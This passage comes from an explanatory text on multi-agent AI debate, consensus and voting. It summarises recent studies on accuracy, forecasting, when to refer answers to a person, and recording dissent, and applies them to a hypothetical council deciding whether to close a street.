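Whether consensus or voting works better may depend on the model's size. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that requiring consensus generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Voting did much better for models with about 8 billion parameters, because those agents often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning without questioning it.

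### When debate has helped

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the mixed results by counting the answers that debate changes after an initial vote. Suppose the vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 14, a minority of the agents has the right answer, and on the remaining 16 none does. If debate corrects 7 of the 14 and 1 of the 16 but overturns 3 of the 70 correct votes, the net gain is 7 + 1 − 3, or 5 questions. So debate helps little when all the agents start with the same answer, and it does harm when bad arguments overturn more correct votes than good arguments fix wrong ones.

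Four debating agents built on the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote on twenty separate answers that used a similar amount of computation. Most of that gain came from 60 questions on moral topics, where accuracy was 50% with debate and 30% with voting. With another small model, OLMo3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and voting 58.2%.

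Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to reasons. They gave an agent its peers' explanations with every mention of the answer deleted, and matched correct and incorrect explanations for length. Correct reasoning moved both models further towards the right answer than incorrect reasoning did, on both tests. The martingale theorem's assumption that every answer counts equally therefore doesn't hold, at least for these models.

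Debate can also help when agents have different information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), three agents forecast the answers to 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All three agents read the same half of the documents about each question, and each received a separate share of the rest. A program combined their final forecasts, giving more weight to confident ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

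| How the agents worked | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| One exchange of forecasts without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| One exchange of forecasts with reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| The same, but every agent had all the documents | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Separate documents and a second exchange with reasons | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Exchanging forecasts without reasons was worse than not talking. Agents did better when each had only part of the evidence than when every agent had all of it, probably because reading the same documents led them to make the same errors. A second exchange removed much of the benefit, which Li and colleagues attribute to agents moving toward the group's opinion after they had already shared most of their private information. Stronger models gained more from discussion.

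If the council uses AI agents to forecast traffic, it could therefore give them partly different evidence, have them share their reasons, and end the discussion early. It should also record their answers before the discussion. If the discussion overturns an initial majority, someone can check the argument that changed the agents' answers.

### Acting on an answer or referring it to a person

Debate can improve accuracy overall and still produce many unanimous errors. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three models from different developers debate exam questions in eight subjects. Debate followed by a majority vote was the most accurate of the basic methods they compared, ahead of a vote without debate. But on 23.9% of the 1,963 questions where the models initially disagreed, they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer. The rate was 12.1% in maths and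 34.8% in law. Of all the models' unanimous final answers, including those to questions on which they had agreed from the start, about 15% were wrong.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to decide when a person should take over. Each model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the system averages these probabilities across models. It then uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the answers above the cut-off include the right one about 95% of the time. If only one answer to a new question is above the cut-off, the system acts on it. If several are, it passes them to a person.

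After the final round, this method held back 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule that required an average probability of at least 0.95 did about as well, holding back 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The main method was much less useful in some subjects. In law, it held back 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so a person would have had to check almost every unanimous answer. In maths, it held back only 11.4% of the wrong answers.

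The 95% figure is an average over questions like those used to set the cut-off. A council might have enough past traffic forecasts to set a cut-off this way, but it has no set of correct answers about whether a street should close.

How agents reached an agreement can be a better sign that they are right than the fact that they agreed. In debates on exam questions, Pitre and colleagues found that reaching consensus correlated only weakly with being right, at about 0.2. The average of their process measures, such as whether agents responded to one another and shared influence, correlated with being right at 0.52 to 0.57. When the initial majority was wrong, debates that scored well on process reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates that scored badly. These scores depend partly on a language model's marks for reasoning, so part of the correlation may come from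 that model giving higher marks when the answer is correct.

### Stopping without consensus

More discussion isn't always the right response to a failed audit. If a round has produced no new arguments and people's private views haven't changed, another round will mostly frustrate them. The panel should then either take a vote or describe its disagreement and let the council decide.

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer distinguished several kinds of meta-consensus in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). People may recognise one another's values as legitimate, accept that disputed factual beliefs are credible, or agree on which options are open and how they relate. On the panel, Ewa could accept that clean air is a legitimate concern, and the others could accept that her livelihood is too. They could also agree that the traffic forecast is uncertain,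 and that the options are full closure with permits and closure outside delivery hours.

Such an agreement can be as superficial as any other, so it needs a test. The auditor could ask Ewa to give the best case for closure and ask Amara whether it is fair, then have them swap roles.

Recording dissent lets the council see what the disagreement is about, but a note that "one member disagreed" is of little use. A good record includes Ewa's reason in words she accepts, the reply she received, and what would change her mind, such as a loading bay she could use at midday. It also distinguishes her position from Ben's, since he supports closure but disputes a factual claim. The council can then act on each point while acknowledging that the panel did not agree.

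Some systems require unanimity instead. In *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation*, Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues (2025) designed one for blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep. It is meant for decisions such as court verdicts, where they think a majority isn't enough. Language models discuss a problem for a fixed number of turns. If they all agree, the system stores the whole discussion. Otherwise, it declares the deliberation "hung", as with a jury, and stores an empty block. A new attempt must use different agents.

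Requiring unanimity protects each member from being outvoted, but it also increases the pressure on the last holdout to give in. A failure to agree also favors whoever prefers the default outcome. If the panel needs unanimity to close the street, Ewa can keep it open by refusing to agree. If it needed unanimity to keep the street open, Amara would have the same power. And if the panel records nothing when it fails to agree, a council loses the arguments it would need to decide what to do next.

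In KITA AI, a failure to converge is a result worth reporting. The system builds an argument graph from the debate and assesses each proposal against several sets of values, such as those of different philosophical traditions or the United Nations' development goals. A policymaker can see who objects to what and why. But language models play the participants in the debate, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output carries the models' biases and doesn't count as consulting the public. The council could use such a system before the panel met to find objections to raise with the residents, but it couldn't report those objections as the residents' own.

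AI agents can also fail to show real disagreement. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) argues that on questions of value, convergence among agents is a failure because the purpose is to find out where different perspectives lead. Using a different model for each perspective significantly reduced artificial consensus in both scenarios the study tested.

Agents that keep disagreeing may need someone to make the decision. In one case in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents spent ten rounds on a time slot that one community wanted for a performance and another for silent prayer. Another agent summarised the positions but had no power to settle the dispute. One agent's proposals increased the time for silence from 10 minutes to 20, but the system's convergence score stayed at 2 or 3 out of 10, so a chair who looked only at the score would have missed that concession.

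In the panel's case, the council has that power. It could close the street for a six-month trial and tell the residents beforehand what it will measure, including traffic on the side roads and missed deliveries at Ewa's shop. It could then check the specific predictions in Ben's and Ewa's recorded objections.
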